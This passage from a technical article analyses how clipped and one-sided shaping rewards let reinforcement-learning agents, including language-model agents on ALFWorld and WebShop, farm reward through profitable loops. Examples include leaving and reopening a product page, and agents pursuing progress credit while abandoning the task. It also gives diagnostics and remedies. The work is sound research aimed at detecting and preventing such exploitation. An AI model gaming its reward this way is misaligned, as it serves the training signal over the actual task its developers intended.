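This is one-sided clipping with $1/N$ as the potential, except that the potential shrinks as the agent explores. The researchers clipped negative differences to avoid penalizing an agent for returning from a new state to a familiar one. They also saw that the agent would then go back and forth across the boundary between new and familiar states.

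An agent earns less reward each time it repeats this kind of loop. Suppose it has visited one state 99 times before and a neighboring state never. If the counts include the current visits, the first crossing to the neighbor earns $1 - 1/100 = 0.99$, the second about 0.49 and the hundredth about 0.005. The hundred crossings earn about 4.5 in total. With a fixed potential, the hundredth crossing would earn as much as the first. In practice, the method estimates novelty from a neural network's prediction error instead of a count, so the decline may be slower or less even.

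To stop the shuttling, the researchers give the bonus only when the agent enters a state for the first time in an episode, so a second lap earns no bonus. With this rule, their agents solved the 12 hardest tasks the researchers tried in MiniGrid, the family of grid tasks that includes LavaCrossing. Every competing method scored zero on at least half of those tasks.

The rule also makes the reward depend on the agent's history, so the reward is no longer a per-step transform. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because it showed only that a bounded per-step transform that rewards gains must give some loop a positive total reward.

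*NovelD*, the follow-up by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, tested the parts of the method separately and found that performance dropped without the first-visit rule. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test of this rule on MiniGrid with five seeds, and NovelD without it failed to learn at all.

Farming would explain both results, but neither group reports how often the agents circled. The cut at zero may also not be the cause. Henaff and colleagues ran the same test on RIDE and AGAC, which don't take a one-sided difference, and both also failed without the terms that reduce the bonus for repeat visits within an episode. RIDE rewards the size of the change in a learned description of the state, and AGAC rewards the gap between the agent's policy and a second policy that tries to predict it. RIDE's bonus is positive in both directions, so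 without such a term a round trip collects an even larger bonus than under a one-sided cut. The common factor seems to be a bonus that is never negative and that the agent can keep collecting within an episode.

NovelD generalizes the bonus to $\max(n(s') - \alpha\,n(s),\ \beta)$, where $n$ is the novelty of a state, and reports that $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$ worked best. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that stays where it is earns half the novelty of its state on every step, so the terms would not cancel even without clipping. The first-visit rule has to suppress that bonus too.

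Removing the clipping made agents worse in the BeBold experiments, but this result probably doesn't count against cancellation. The description implies that both versions still rewarded only the first visit to a state in each episode. If so, returning to a state earned zero with or without clipping, and neither version had the penalties that make a loop's rewards cancel. The experiment then tested only penalties for entering familiar states for the first time in an episode.

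The first-visit rule works only if the agent's software can recognize a state it has seen before. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, the observation includes a step counter, so no two observations in an episode are the same and every visit counts as a first visit. Henaff and colleagues found that standard NovelD failed completely on the two tasks they used to examine this. Counting map positions instead of whole observations solved the first task, a chain of rooms, but not the second, while counting the game's text messages solved the second but not the first.

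## A clipped progress reward for language-model agents, checked during training

The LavaCrossing runs are weak evidence about two-sided clipping. Chen and colleagues trained agents with a progress reward clipped to ±0.3, using a potential that can fall by much more than that in one step. They also recorded the potential throughout training, which let them measure how much extra reward the clipping had added.

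The method, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS), clips only the shaping reward. The outcome reward, which the agent gets for completing the task, reaches the learning algorithm separately and unclipped.

### Progress as a graph of conditions

DARS divides a task into conditions and links each one to the conditions it depends on. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an agent putting a mug on a desk must find the mug, pick it up and place it, so each condition after the first depends on the one before it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the required size and color depend on the product type, but the price does not.

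After each attempt, a second language model, the annotator, reads the transcript and lists which conditions each step verified, broke or repaired. A repair only lifts the break. The condition earns credit again once a step verifies it, which can happen in the same step or later. A fixed formula then gives the potential:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i\,w_i.$$

Here $M$ is the number of conditions, and $S_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ is verified and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if everything that condition $i$ depends on is unbroken. Otherwise it is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of links to the nearest broken condition. A verified condition one link below a broken condition keeps 37% of its credit, and a verified condition two links below keeps 14%. The reward for each step is the clipped change in $\Phi$.

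The ALFWorld and WebShop runs use GiGPO, a learning algorithm that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. The agent attempts each task eight times. GiGPO compares the total rewards of the eight attempts, and it also compares actions that the agent took from the same state by the discounted rewards that followed them. Each comparison produces a score, and the sum of the two scores determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. With DARS, the first comparison uses the outcome reward and the second uses the shaping reward.

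With this reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 96.9% of unseen ALFWorld games after 500 training steps, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO alone, though Chen and colleagues trained only one agent with each method. But a high success rate doesn't rule out farming, as the ring of four states showed.

### A break that costs less than its repair

Chen and colleagues give an example of how the clipping can go wrong. Suppose an agent has verified all three conditions in a chain, then breaks the first, repairs it, and verifies it again in a separate step.

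| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Clipped at ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.168 | −0.832 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Verify it again | 1 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| **One lap** | | 0 | **+0.3** |

After the break, the second and third conditions keep 37% and 14% of their credit, so the potential falls to $(0.368 + 0.135)/3 = 0.168$. The repair restores both to full credit, and the verification adds the first condition back. The graph ends where it began, but the agent has gained 0.3. By the earlier identity, this gain is the 0.532 in losses that clipping removed minus the 0.232 in gains that it removed.

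The lap gives a net reward only because the recovery takes two steps. If the agent repairs and verifies the condition in a single step, the potential rises by 0.832 at once, clipping reduces that to 0.3, and the lap gives none. Repairs do occur without a verification in the same step, at least once in 120 of 2,327 annotated ALFWorld attempts.

GiGPO discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, which lowers the return from the lap to about 0.26. Without clipping, the same three steps would return about −0.06 at that discount, so clipping makes this lap profitable.

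### How much the clipping paid out

The potential starts at zero, so without clipping or discounting the shaping rewards in an attempt add up to the final potential. Chen and colleagues define the clipping excess as the difference:

$$\text{excess} = \sum_t \mathrm{clip}(\Delta\Phi_t) - \Phi_{\text{final}}.$$

Each lap in the example adds 0.3 to the excess. In many attempts the excess is negative, because clipping also cuts off gains. In one recorded WebShop attempt, the agent opened the page of a suitable lamp and met all four conditions, which raised the potential by 1, but it received a reward of only 0.3. It then left the page, so two conditions no longer held, and came back, receiving rewards of −0.3 and +0.3. The clipped rewards add up to 0.3 and the final potential is 1, so the excess is −0.7, all of it from the first click.

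Chen and colleagues calculated the excess for all 57,600 attempts in three 150-step ALFWorld training runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also counted the attempts in which the agent broke a condition and later repaired it.

| Measure | Range over the three runs |
|---|---|
| Attempts with a break-and-repair cycle | 1.2–1.5% |
| Positive excess as a share of all positive credit | 1.1–1.4% |
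| Mean excess per attempt | −0.003 to −0.004 |
| Attempts with an excess above +0.05 | 0.8–1.0% |
| Attempts with an excess below −0.05 | 2.9–3.3% |

On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. This doesn't rule out farming, because there could still be a few profitable loops among many clipped gains. But an agent that was learning to farm would collect more excess as training went on, and positive excess showed no upward trend. It stayed between 0.5% and 2.1% of positive credit in every block of 25 training steps.

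The cycle counts are harder to interpret because the annotator in these runs read only failed attempts, and failures became much less common. The share of all attempts with a recorded cycle was 0.6–0.7% in the first block, peaked at 1.6–2.3% in the middle of training, and ended at 1.0–1.6%. Chen and colleagues report that in ALFWorld training with this model, the number of annotated attempts fell from about 116 to 14 out of 128 per step. If the three runs followed a similar path, the share of failed attempts that contained a cycle rose from under 1% to roughly 10%.

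That increase may have nothing to do with farming. An agent has to make progress before it can lose any, and late in training even a failed attempt probably includes more progress. The excess share is a better guide because an attempt without annotations adds to neither the excess nor the graph credit. It still overstates what cycles earned. If an agent breaks the first condition of a finished chain and never repairs it, it loses 0.3 instead of 0.832, and the difference counts as positive excess although the agent gained nothing.

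The excess measures exactly how clipping changed the rewards, because the agent trained on the annotator's account of what happened. It is less certain whether the agent really broke and repaired something. Six reviewers checked 54 annotations, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and judged 34 correct, 12 slightly wrong and 8 seriously wrong. In a separate test, the annotator read 1,000 failed attempts twice, and only 54–65% of the repairs it listed on one reading also appeared on the other. This inconsistency could make farming harder to learn, because the same behavior would not always earn the same reward.

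### Were breaks too rare to exploit?

Agents didn't farm the reward, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was because breaks were rare. Steps with negative credit made up 0.4% of steps in ALFWorld and 3.3–5% in WebShop when they trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. An agent would have to cause breaks repeatedly to profit from the clipping, and they saw no sign of this.

Rare breaks early in training could keep an agent from discovering the loop, which is one of the four conditions for farming. Rare breaks late in training don't explain an absence of farming, because an agent that had learned to farm would cause them often. The agents did encounter cycles, in 1.2–1.5% of each run's 19,200 attempts, or about 230 to 290 attempts per run.

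A simpler explanation is that ALFWorld has few laps worth repeating. The three-condition example can hardly occur there, because an agent that has verified all three conditions of a one-object task has finished it, and the episode ends. A task with two objects has six conditions, which makes a profitable lap more feasible. Suppose an agent puts the first of two pillows on a sofa and then takes it off. The annotator's instructions count this as breaking two conditions, so the potential falls by 0.333, which clipping reduces to 0.3. If the agent restores the two conditions in separate steps, it earns 0.167 twice, for a net gain of about 0.03 per lap.

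The agent can gain more reward per lap in heating tasks, which have a chain of four conditions. If it breaks the pick-up condition after heating the object, then repairs and verifies that condition in separate steps, it gains about 0.11.

Small returns don't guarantee safety, because GiGPO in these runs divided the differences in return within each comparison by their spread. If all other actions from a state lead to the same return, an action that earns 0.03 more gets the same score as one that earns 0.3 more.

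The decision to annotate only failed attempts may have mattered more. In both comparisons, successful attempts kept their ordinary outcome reward and received no graph credit. An agent could therefore collect credit for laps only in attempts that failed, which meant giving up the reward for success. Chen and colleagues left successful attempts unannotated because they had already met every condition, but doing so also removes the incentive to do a few laps and then finish.

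### A profitable lap in the web shop

WebShop lacked that protection, and there the annotator read every attempt in the standard runs. In one recorded attempt, the agent had to buy an HDMI cable that met eight conditions. It searched, opened the right product (+0.3 after clipping), selected the size and then the color (+0.125 each), and bought the cable. The purchase earned no shaping reward because the agent had already met every condition.

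If the agent had left the page instead of buying, then under the annotator's instructions it would have lost the size, the color and four product attributes, but kept the product type and the price.

| Action | Change in potential | Clipped at ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the search page | −0.75 | −0.3 |
| Search again | 0 | 0 |
| Open the same product | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Select the size | +0.125 | +0.125 |
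| Select the color | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| **One lap** | 0 | **+0.25** |

With GiGPO's discount, the lap is worth about +0.18 in shaping reward when the agent could buy the cable, and buying is worth 0, so the comparison between actions would favor leaving the page. Without clipping, the lap would be worth about −0.09 and the comparison would favor buying.

Short episodes limit this loop but don't prevent it. *GAGPO* (2026), which introduces another training method for the same two benchmarks, gives the usual limits as 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, with episodes ending earlier on success. In 15 actions, the agent could select its cable, do two laps and still buy it. It would get the same outcome reward as without the laps, but 1.05 in shaping reward instead of 0.55.

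Chen and colleagues report no attempt of this kind, but they counted clipping excess over training only on ALFWorld, where clipping matters less than on WebShop. The rewards they used had a correlation of 0.99 on ALFWorld and 0.91 on WebShop with rewards from an unclipped version of the potential, which also treats multiple breaks slightly differently. The low excess in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence about WebShop, or about any task where one step can undo several gains.

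### Whether the outcome reward holds farming in check

The separate outcome reward could discourage farming, because an attempt that circles until it runs out of steps scores lower than attempts that finish. Feng and colleagues found that GiGPO performed much worse on every task when they removed the comparison between whole attempts. They used no shaping reward, so their result shows that the comparison helps agents learn, but not that it stops them from farming.

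The comparison also has a gap when all eight attempts fail, because their outcome rewards then differ only by small penalties for invalid actions. The shaping reward therefore largely determines what the agent learns. This happens most often early in training, when an agent is also most likely to learn a bad habit.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four turns per question. When the agent received the graph credit and the usual outcome reward, but no extra reward for committing to an answer, its accuracy peaked early. From training step 330 onwards, it made three searches on every validation question and got none right. Repeated searches earned no new credit, so the agent wasn't collecting reward by looping. But it still kept its partial credit and abandoned the task, despite the four-turn limit and the outcome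 reward.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that edit videos. The researchers added a reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, to the reward for the finished video. After 30 updates, the reward for habits kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when they trained on the outcome alone. This failure did not involve clipping, but it shows that agents can over-pursue a progress reward even when they are also rewarded for the outcome.

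### Paying only for progress

An earlier ALFWorld experiment by Chen and colleagues is a more direct test because it kept GiGPO's separate outcome comparison and changed the shaping reward. They based the potential on milestones in the simulated household instead of an annotated graph. One agent received both gains and losses, another only gains, and a third only losses.

In the gains-only version, the number of steps that earned positive credit rose from 8.6 per episode in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The annotated graphs have three to six conditions for most ALFWorld tasks. If there were about as many milestones, an agent could earn credit 17 times in an episode only by reaching some of them repeatedly, as it would if it were farming the reward. However, the drop in success is small, and Chen and colleagues don't report how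 often agents repeated particular loops.

With losses only, success stayed near 3%. The version with both gains and losses avoided both problems.

If the gains-only agent was farming, ALFWorld's short episodes and the outcome reward weren't enough to prevent it. The more likely reason for the low excess under two-sided clipping is that laps earned so little. When only gains count, every repeated milestone earns its full reward, but with a limit of ±0.3, most breaks in ALFWorld lose about as much reward as their repair earns. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the clipping fixed and vary the episode length and the weight of the outcome reward independently.

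### WebShop with and without the limit

On WebShop, Chen and colleagues compared the limit of 0.3 with a limit of 1, which never changes a reward. They trained the smaller model for 150 steps with each limit and tested it on 256 shopping tasks. The task score gives partial credit for purchases that meet some of the requirements.

| Shaping reward | Success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GiGPO alone) | 65.9% | 84.9% |
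| Clipped at ±0.3 | 63.0% | 77.6% |
| Unclipped | 67.7% | 85.8% |

With the tighter limit of ±0.3, the agent did worse than with no shaping. A second training run at that limit gave almost the same success rate, 63.2%, so the low result is probably not a fluke. The unclipped result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues compared the settings on the same tasks they used to report the scores.

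A simpler explanation for this result is that clipping at ±0.3 hides differences between good steps, although farming would produce a similar result. On a task with eight conditions, opening a product that meets three of them earns 0.3, the same as opening one that meets all eight. An agent that learns from these rewards has less reason to look for the better product, even if it never returns to a page. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success to the loss of these large changes in potential.

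The larger drop in task score doesn't show whether agents farmed the reward either, since they might have bought products that matched fewer requirements or used up their 15 actions without buying anything. Counting how often agents left and reopened the same product, as in the HDMI example, would distinguish farming from poor choices, but Chen and colleagues report no such count for these runs. They also didn't test any limit between 0.3 and 1. A limit of 0.75, for example, would have left the HDMI lap unprofitable while still reducing the largest gains.

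## Looping that does not pay

Counting how often an agent reopens the same product would show that it repeats a loop, but not that the loop is profitable. Agents also circle because they are lost or because they learned a bad habit in training, and some keep repeating a loop that earns them far less than finishing would. Changing the reward to make loops unprofitable can't help those agents, because they would already earn more by finishing.

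### A reward for relieving needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a reward modeled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three internal needs, which start at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount $g$ at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, picking up an object lowers the second by 1, and opening, closing or unlocking a door lowers the third by 1. After each change, the software clips every need to the range from 0 to 1. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

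$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

The clipping acts on the needs before the subtraction. The needs are part of the state, so the reward is still the change in a potential, $\Phi = -D$, where $D$ is the drive. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode telescope to $D_0 - D_T$. The drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and can't fall below zero, so no episode can earn more than 0.75 from it. Metoyer proves the same cap for the discounted sum, which equals the starting drive minus a weighted total of the later drives. The weights and drives are never negative, so this sum can't exceed 0.75.

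This reward omits the factor $\gamma$ used in exact shaping, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. At each step it is lower than $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ by $(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$, which is at most 0.03 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Suppose an agent drops a key and picks it up again once every ten steps, with $g = 1/20$ and the other two needs constant. In the nine steps after a pick-up, the second need rises from 0 to 0.45, and the agent's rewards total $-0.45^2 = -0.2025$. The next pick-up gives a reward of 0.2025, so each lap totals zero, or slightly less with discounting because the negative rewards come first.

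### Farming at a loss

Agents learned to loop anyway. In DoorKey, a MiniGrid task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer trained agents with PPO on the task reward, which is at most 1, plus the drive reward. Metoyer classed an agent as a farmer if it averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode at the end of training and had not learned the task.

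| Growth of needs per step | Farmers |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

In recorded episodes, the farmers at the fastest growth rate used all 640 steps and spent 48–63% of their actions trying to pick up or drop something. Their drive reward totaled −1.54 to −1.27 per episode. By the telescoping sum, they ended with an average drive of 2.02 to 2.29, out of a possible 3. They had kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum.

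To find out how much reward the agents were giving up, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts and replayed it with the drive reward included. At $g = 1/20$, this comparison was inconclusive, because on 35 layouts the shortest solution earned no more than the 0.75 that an unsuccessful agent could in principle collect. When Metoyer allowed the solution to include one extra drop and pick-up of the key, the best solution earned at least 0.966 on every layout. The farmers averaged −0.936 on the same layouts, and the best of their 1,749 unsuccessful episodes earned −0.535.

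The better solutions included the extra pick-up on 199 of the 200 layouts. So a repeat can be part of the best available plan, and an agent that repeats an event once or twice isn't necessarily farming.

Metoyer made these comparisons after the experiments, using solutions planned with the whole map in view. The agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch, so they might not have been able to do as well. Still, it's hard to see the farmers' loop as a rational response to their reward. Because the loop relieves one need, it does beat standing still from the start, which earns about −2.1. Training may have stopped at that improvement.

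In KeyCorridor, where the agent unlocks a door to reach a ball, repeated key pick-ups became less common during training. At $g = 1/20$, the median peaked early at 28.3 pick-ups per episode, compared with 5.7 for agents trained on the task reward alone. By the end, the median was between 1.0 and 1.7 at every growth rate tested, and every agent solved the task. Metoyer had predicted persistent farming here too, and the experiments don't explain why it lasted in only one of the tasks.

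By contrast, looping was worth more than finishing the task when Metoyer trained DoorKey agents on a fixed bonus for each event, with no loss as needs grew back. All 20 agents looped to collect it repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups and a total bonus of 77 per episode. If that bonus is spread evenly over 640 steps, its discounted value is about 12 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that finishes promptly gets at most 1 for the task, plus the bonus for the few events along the way.

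### The role of advantage normalization

The agents with the fixed bonus trained without advantage normalization, a setting that turned out to matter a great deal for the loop that doesn't pay. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic expected, and PPO uses it to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage that action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual normalization, which subtracts the mean $\mu_A$ of a batch of advantages and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

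$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}.$$

When needs grew by 1/40 per step, 27 of 60 agents trained with normalization farmed the key, across three sizes of the drive reward. Without normalization, none of 60 did, and all of them solved the task. Metoyer had not predicted this difference but registered it as a prediction for the next round, in which 9 of 20 agents farmed the key with normalization and 0 of 20 did without it (p = 0.0006).

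Normalization changes how far each batch of experience moves the policy, but it doesn't change the reward for a lap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two groups of rewards, one of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In the same way, a batch in which an agent only handles the key can move its policy about as far as a batch in which it reaches the goal.

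*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes a related effect. As an agent runs out of ways to improve, its advantages should shrink and its updates should fade. Normalization scales the advantages back up, so estimation errors become a large training signal. When the researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems without normalization, it learned the training problems about as well as it did with normalization and did better on unseen ones.

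Either effect could keep an agent in a loop with a lap return near zero, but nobody has tested them on the key farmers. Metoyer did test two other explanations, and both failed:

- Agents might settle into farming before they first find the goal. Starting them in the goal room early in training should then have helped, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.
- Farming might follow the discounted benefit of repeated pick-ups over a single one. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.95 cut this benefit by more than half, but 7 of 10 agents farmed before and after the change. When Metoyer slowed the growth of needs and enlarged the reward to keep the benefit the same, none of 10 did.

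The first result casts some doubt on the idea that agents farm the dense reward because they encounter it first. That idea may still hold for loops that earn a net reward, which this experiment didn't include.

When trained on the DoorKey task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents learned the task with normalization on, and none of 20 learned it with normalization off. Metoyer doesn't recommend turning it off.

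Looping also failed to help when Metoyer gave agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents with this action solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and none of the 40 trained with normalization off did. The first use of the action earns up to 0.75, and each later use only recovers the reward lost as the needs grew since the last reset. When replayed on the 200 layouts, these agents typically earned about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned with the same action available.

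These agents' frequent presses are poor evidence that they had learned to press. Most of their policies were close to random, and an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press about 91 times in a full episode. When Metoyer penalized each press by 0.1 in one of the settings, all 20 agents solved the task.

### Loops under exact shaping

Agents can also get stuck in loops when the shaping reward has exactly the potential-based form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found this when they reduced the agent's view from seven-by-seven squares to five-by-five. On SimpleCrossing, the easier map without lava, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Almost all of these agents' training episodes ran out of time, and when they always took their most probable action, they looped in every test episode. All 10 agents with the same potential and the larger view learned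 the task, as did all 10 with the smaller view and no shaping.

In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. This looks like a profitable loop, but the totals are undiscounted, so they include the small reward that negative potentials give at every step. An agent that stayed at a constant distance from the goal, about two thirds to four fifths of the starting distance, would collect as much as the episodes that ran out of time.

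The discount used in training reverses the order. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 1 from shaping and about 0.78 from the task, while one that circles until time runs out earns at most 1 from shaping and nothing from the task.

To test whether the per-step reward was responsible, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-final state, which turns that reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 agents still failed, one with a random seed that had failed before and one with a seed that had previously succeeded. The other two seeds that had failed before now succeeded.

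The per-step reward therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't rule it out as a partial cause, because the shift also lowered the reward for the last step by 1. With a starting distance of 12, the shaping reward for entering the goal becomes about −0.92, which nearly cancels a task reward of 0.94 and leaves the agent with about 0.03 when it succeeds. After 500,000 steps, five of the 10 agents were still succeeding in under 5% of training episodes, compared with three before the shift. The smaller reward for reaching the goal could account for some of the new failures.

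The cause of the SimpleCrossing failures is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn its estimates from such a small view, or that reward normalization may have changed the scale of the shaping, but they tested neither. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives some support to the first idea. In a different control problem, variation from hidden parts of the state distorted the critic's estimates, and learning settled on a policy 35% worse than the best one available to the agent. Giving the agent memory didn't help, but changing how far the learner looked ahead before relying on the critic did. The same change would be easy to test on SimpleCrossing.

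### Telling the cases apart

A designer who sees an agent circling can check in three steps whether the loop yields a net gain in reward and whether a transform such as clipping causes any gain.

The first step is to recompute the lap return from logged states, with and without the transform. The log must include the base reward and the potential at every step, and enough information to identify the full state. In DoorKey, the full state includes the needs. If the log recorded only the map and the key, picking up the key for the first time and putting it back would look like a lap that earned about 0.25 from the second need, although the agent had moved to a different state, where that need was lower. The clipping excess in the previous section is a similar comparison over whole attempts.

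The second check is to compare looping with finishing. As on the ring, a loop of $L$ steps with a discounted lap return $R$ is worth repeating if $R/(1-\gamma^L)$ exceeds the return from the best finishing path that starts at the same state. Both returns should use the discount and rewards from training. If the agent doesn't repeat an exact lap, the discounted return of the whole logged episode can replace the formula.

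| Case | Repeating | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Four-state ring, clipped at ±1 | 41.7 | 3.58 |
| The same ring, unclipped | −10 | 9.41 |
| One-sided bonus in MiniGrid | about 3.3 | about 1.7 |
| Fixed event bonus in DoorKey | about 12 | at most 1, plus a few bonuses |
| Key farming at growth 1/20 | −0.94 on average | at least 0.97 |
| Exact shaping with a five-by-five view | at most 1 | about 1.8 |

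A single finishing path that beats the loop shows that the loop isn't the best policy. It is harder to show that the loop is worth repeating, because the designer might have missed a better way to finish. This nearly happened in DoorKey, where the shortest solution didn't seem to beat the loop on 35 layouts until Metoyer added a pick-up.

The third check is to retrain the agent with the transform removed and everything else unchanged. If the loop gave a net positive reward only with the transform, and the agent stops circling without it, the transform is very likely the cause. If the agent keeps circling, something else can sustain the behavior.

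Retraining an agent without a setting can't replace calculating whether its loop pays, because removing the setting can also stop a loop that never paid. In DoorKey, turning off advantage normalization stopped such a loop. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) reports another example, from language models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities. Models trained with a clipped objective were 25 to 450 times as likely as matched models trained without clipping to get stuck repeating text until the end of their response. Repeating text earned no reward, so the clipping must have affected the models in some way other than making loops pay.

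The retraining step also needs enough runs. If the shifted potential had fixed every agent on SimpleCrossing, failures would have dropped from 3 of 10 to none. But if the shift had no effect and three of the 20 runs were going to fail anyway, all three would still be among the 10 runs without the shift about 11% of the time by chance. With 20 runs per setting and the same failure rates, the chance of such a split would be about 1%.

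## Keeping rewards bounded without creating paying loops

If retraining shows that clipping lets the agent gain reward by going in a loop, the designer can usually keep rewards bounded by limiting the base reward, the potential or the learner's estimates instead of clipping the shaped reward. Each of these limits can allow the shaping rewards to cancel around a loop. Some need extra memory, and some lose their guarantee in tasks with random outcomes.

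### Bounding the potential

The simplest remedy is base-only clipping, which keeps the cancellation but hides how large the base rewards are. It bounds the combined reward only if the potential is bounded too. If no potential is larger than $B$ in absolute value, then

$$|\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)| \le (1+\gamma)\,B.$$

$F$ is largest in magnitude when a step goes between potentials of $-B$ and $B$. If all potentials have the same sign, the two terms in $F$ partly offset each other, and $F$ stays within $\pm B$. If the base reward is also clipped at $\pm c$, every combined reward then lies within $\pm(c + B)$.

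Some potentials are naturally bounded, such as the one Chen and colleagues use, which stays between 0 and 1. Others, such as the distance to a target in an open world, can grow indefinitely. The designer can pass an unbounded potential through tanh before taking the difference, because the 1999 theorem allows any bounded function of the state as a potential.

On the ring, applying tanh to the potentials turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.762, 0.964 and 0.995. The changes around a lap are then +0.762, +0.202, +0.031 and −0.995, which sum to zero. Applying tanh to the changes instead of the potentials gave a lap return of +1.29.

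The guidance is weaker where the curve flattens. The agent now earns 0.031 for the step from C to D, less than the step penalty of 0.1. Clipping the potential at 1 would be worse, because B, C and D would all have potential 1 and the agent would get no guidance beyond B. Dividing the potential by 3 keeps the three gains equal, but the designer has to know the largest potential in advance.

A designer can also bound the inputs to the potential, as Metoyer did with the agent's needs. Final states must still have potential zero. With discounting, a minimum potential of 0.2 that also applied to final states would give the agent a small bonus for ending the episode early.

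### Scaling the potential

If the designer can't move the limit, for example because a library clips the sum, shrinking the potential can keep the reward for every step of a loop within the limit. If we multiply the ring's potentials by $k$, each climbing step earns $k - 0.1$ and the fall earns $-3k - 0.1$, so a limit of 1 doesn't clip any of these rewards for positive $k$ up to 0.3. At $k = 0.25$, the largest loss is 0.85 and a lap earns −0.4, the same as without shaping.

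Clipping still changes the reward for entering the goal. The step from D has a combined reward of $10 - 0.75 = 9.25$, which clipping cuts to 1. The −0.75 should cancel the potential that the agent gained on the way up, but after clipping it no longer affects the reward.

This matters if the agent can reach the goal from more than one state. Suppose B also has a door to the goal, with the same base reward of 10.

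| Reward, with potentials scaled by 0.25 | A → B → goal | A → B → C → D → goal |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Combined reward, unclipped | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Combined reward, clipped at ±1 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Base reward clipped at ±1, then shaped | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With sum clipping, the agent takes the longer route because it keeps the potential it gained at C and D. Clipping only the base reward, before adding the shaping term, restores the correct ranking of the routes, and the scaled potential keeps every combined reward within ±1. Base-only clipping with a small potential is therefore the better default when the designer can choose whether to clip before or after shaping.

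A smaller potential may also guide the agent less. Müller and Kudenko work out when shaping helps at the very start of Q-learning, when all value estimates equal the same number $Q_{\text{init}}$. The first update raises the estimate for a step towards the goal only if

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

Without discounting, a climbing step on the ring meets this condition only if $k$ is above 0.1. At or below that value, progress still earns more than waiting, but the agent has to try both to learn this.

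The usable range for the ring is therefore 0.1 to 0.3. A longer climb narrows this range, because the fall grows with the number of steps. With nine or more steps, no scale both rewards every step of progress and keeps the fall within the limit.

Müller and Kudenko also derive limits for the steps that end an episode. In a task that gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with initial estimates of zero, the potential should lie between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 makes entering the goal look like a loss, and one below 0 makes ending the episode anywhere look like a gain. These limits affect how fast the agent learns but not which policies are optimal.

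The effect on learning can be large. In an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, each state's potential was the best possible return from that state, which is about as informative as a potential can be. An agent whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

Scaling the potential also does little if the software divides rewards by their recent spread before clipping them, as `VecNormalize` does.

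### Carrying the remainder forward

Another remedy keeps the limit on the sum but remembers what clipping removed. Let $x_t$ be the combined reward at step $t$ and $m_t$ the remainder from earlier steps, starting at zero. The agent receives

$$p_t = \mathrm{clip}(x_t + m_t),$$

and whatever is left over becomes the next remainder:

$$m_{t+1} = x_t + m_t - p_t.$$

On the ring, with the original potentials and a limit of 1, the first two laps go as follows.

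| Step | Combined reward | Paid, first lap | Remainder | Paid, second lap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| B → C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C → D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
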